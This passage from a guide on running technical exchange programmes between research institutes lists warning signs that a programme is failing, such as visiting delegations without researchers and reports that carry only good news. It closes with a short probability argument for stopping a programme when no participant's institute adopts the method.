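Organisers do not need a statistical result to notice that a programme is going badly. They can look for these signs at every review point:

- **Delegations without researchers.** Most of the visitors are managers or diplomats, and few have run a test in the past year.
- **Repeated introductory sessions.** The third visit opens with the same overview as the first. The usual reason is that one side keeps sending new people, or that the host has nothing further it is willing to show.
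- **No use of the work at home.** A year later the home institute cannot name a real test in which it used the method.
- **Participants in unrelated jobs.** They learned the skill, but no longer have any reason to use it or anyone to teach.
- **Only good news.** Every report praises the visit and none mentions a failed experiment. Real technical work produces plenty of failures, so the visitors were probably not doing much of it, or did not feel free to say so.

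Any one of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A first visit may need a diplomat to settle the terms, and a method may go unused because the institute had no suitable model to test that year. But two signs at the same review are a good reason to change the programme.

If no participant's home institute is using the work after a full round, the partners should consider stopping. Even a small programme can give fairly clear evidence of failure. If 15% of participants typically got their institutes to adopt a method, the chance that none of 20 would do so is only about 4% (0.85²⁰), provided that they work in separate institutes. Zero adoptions would therefore suggest that the true rate is below 15%, even if the participants enjoyed the programme.
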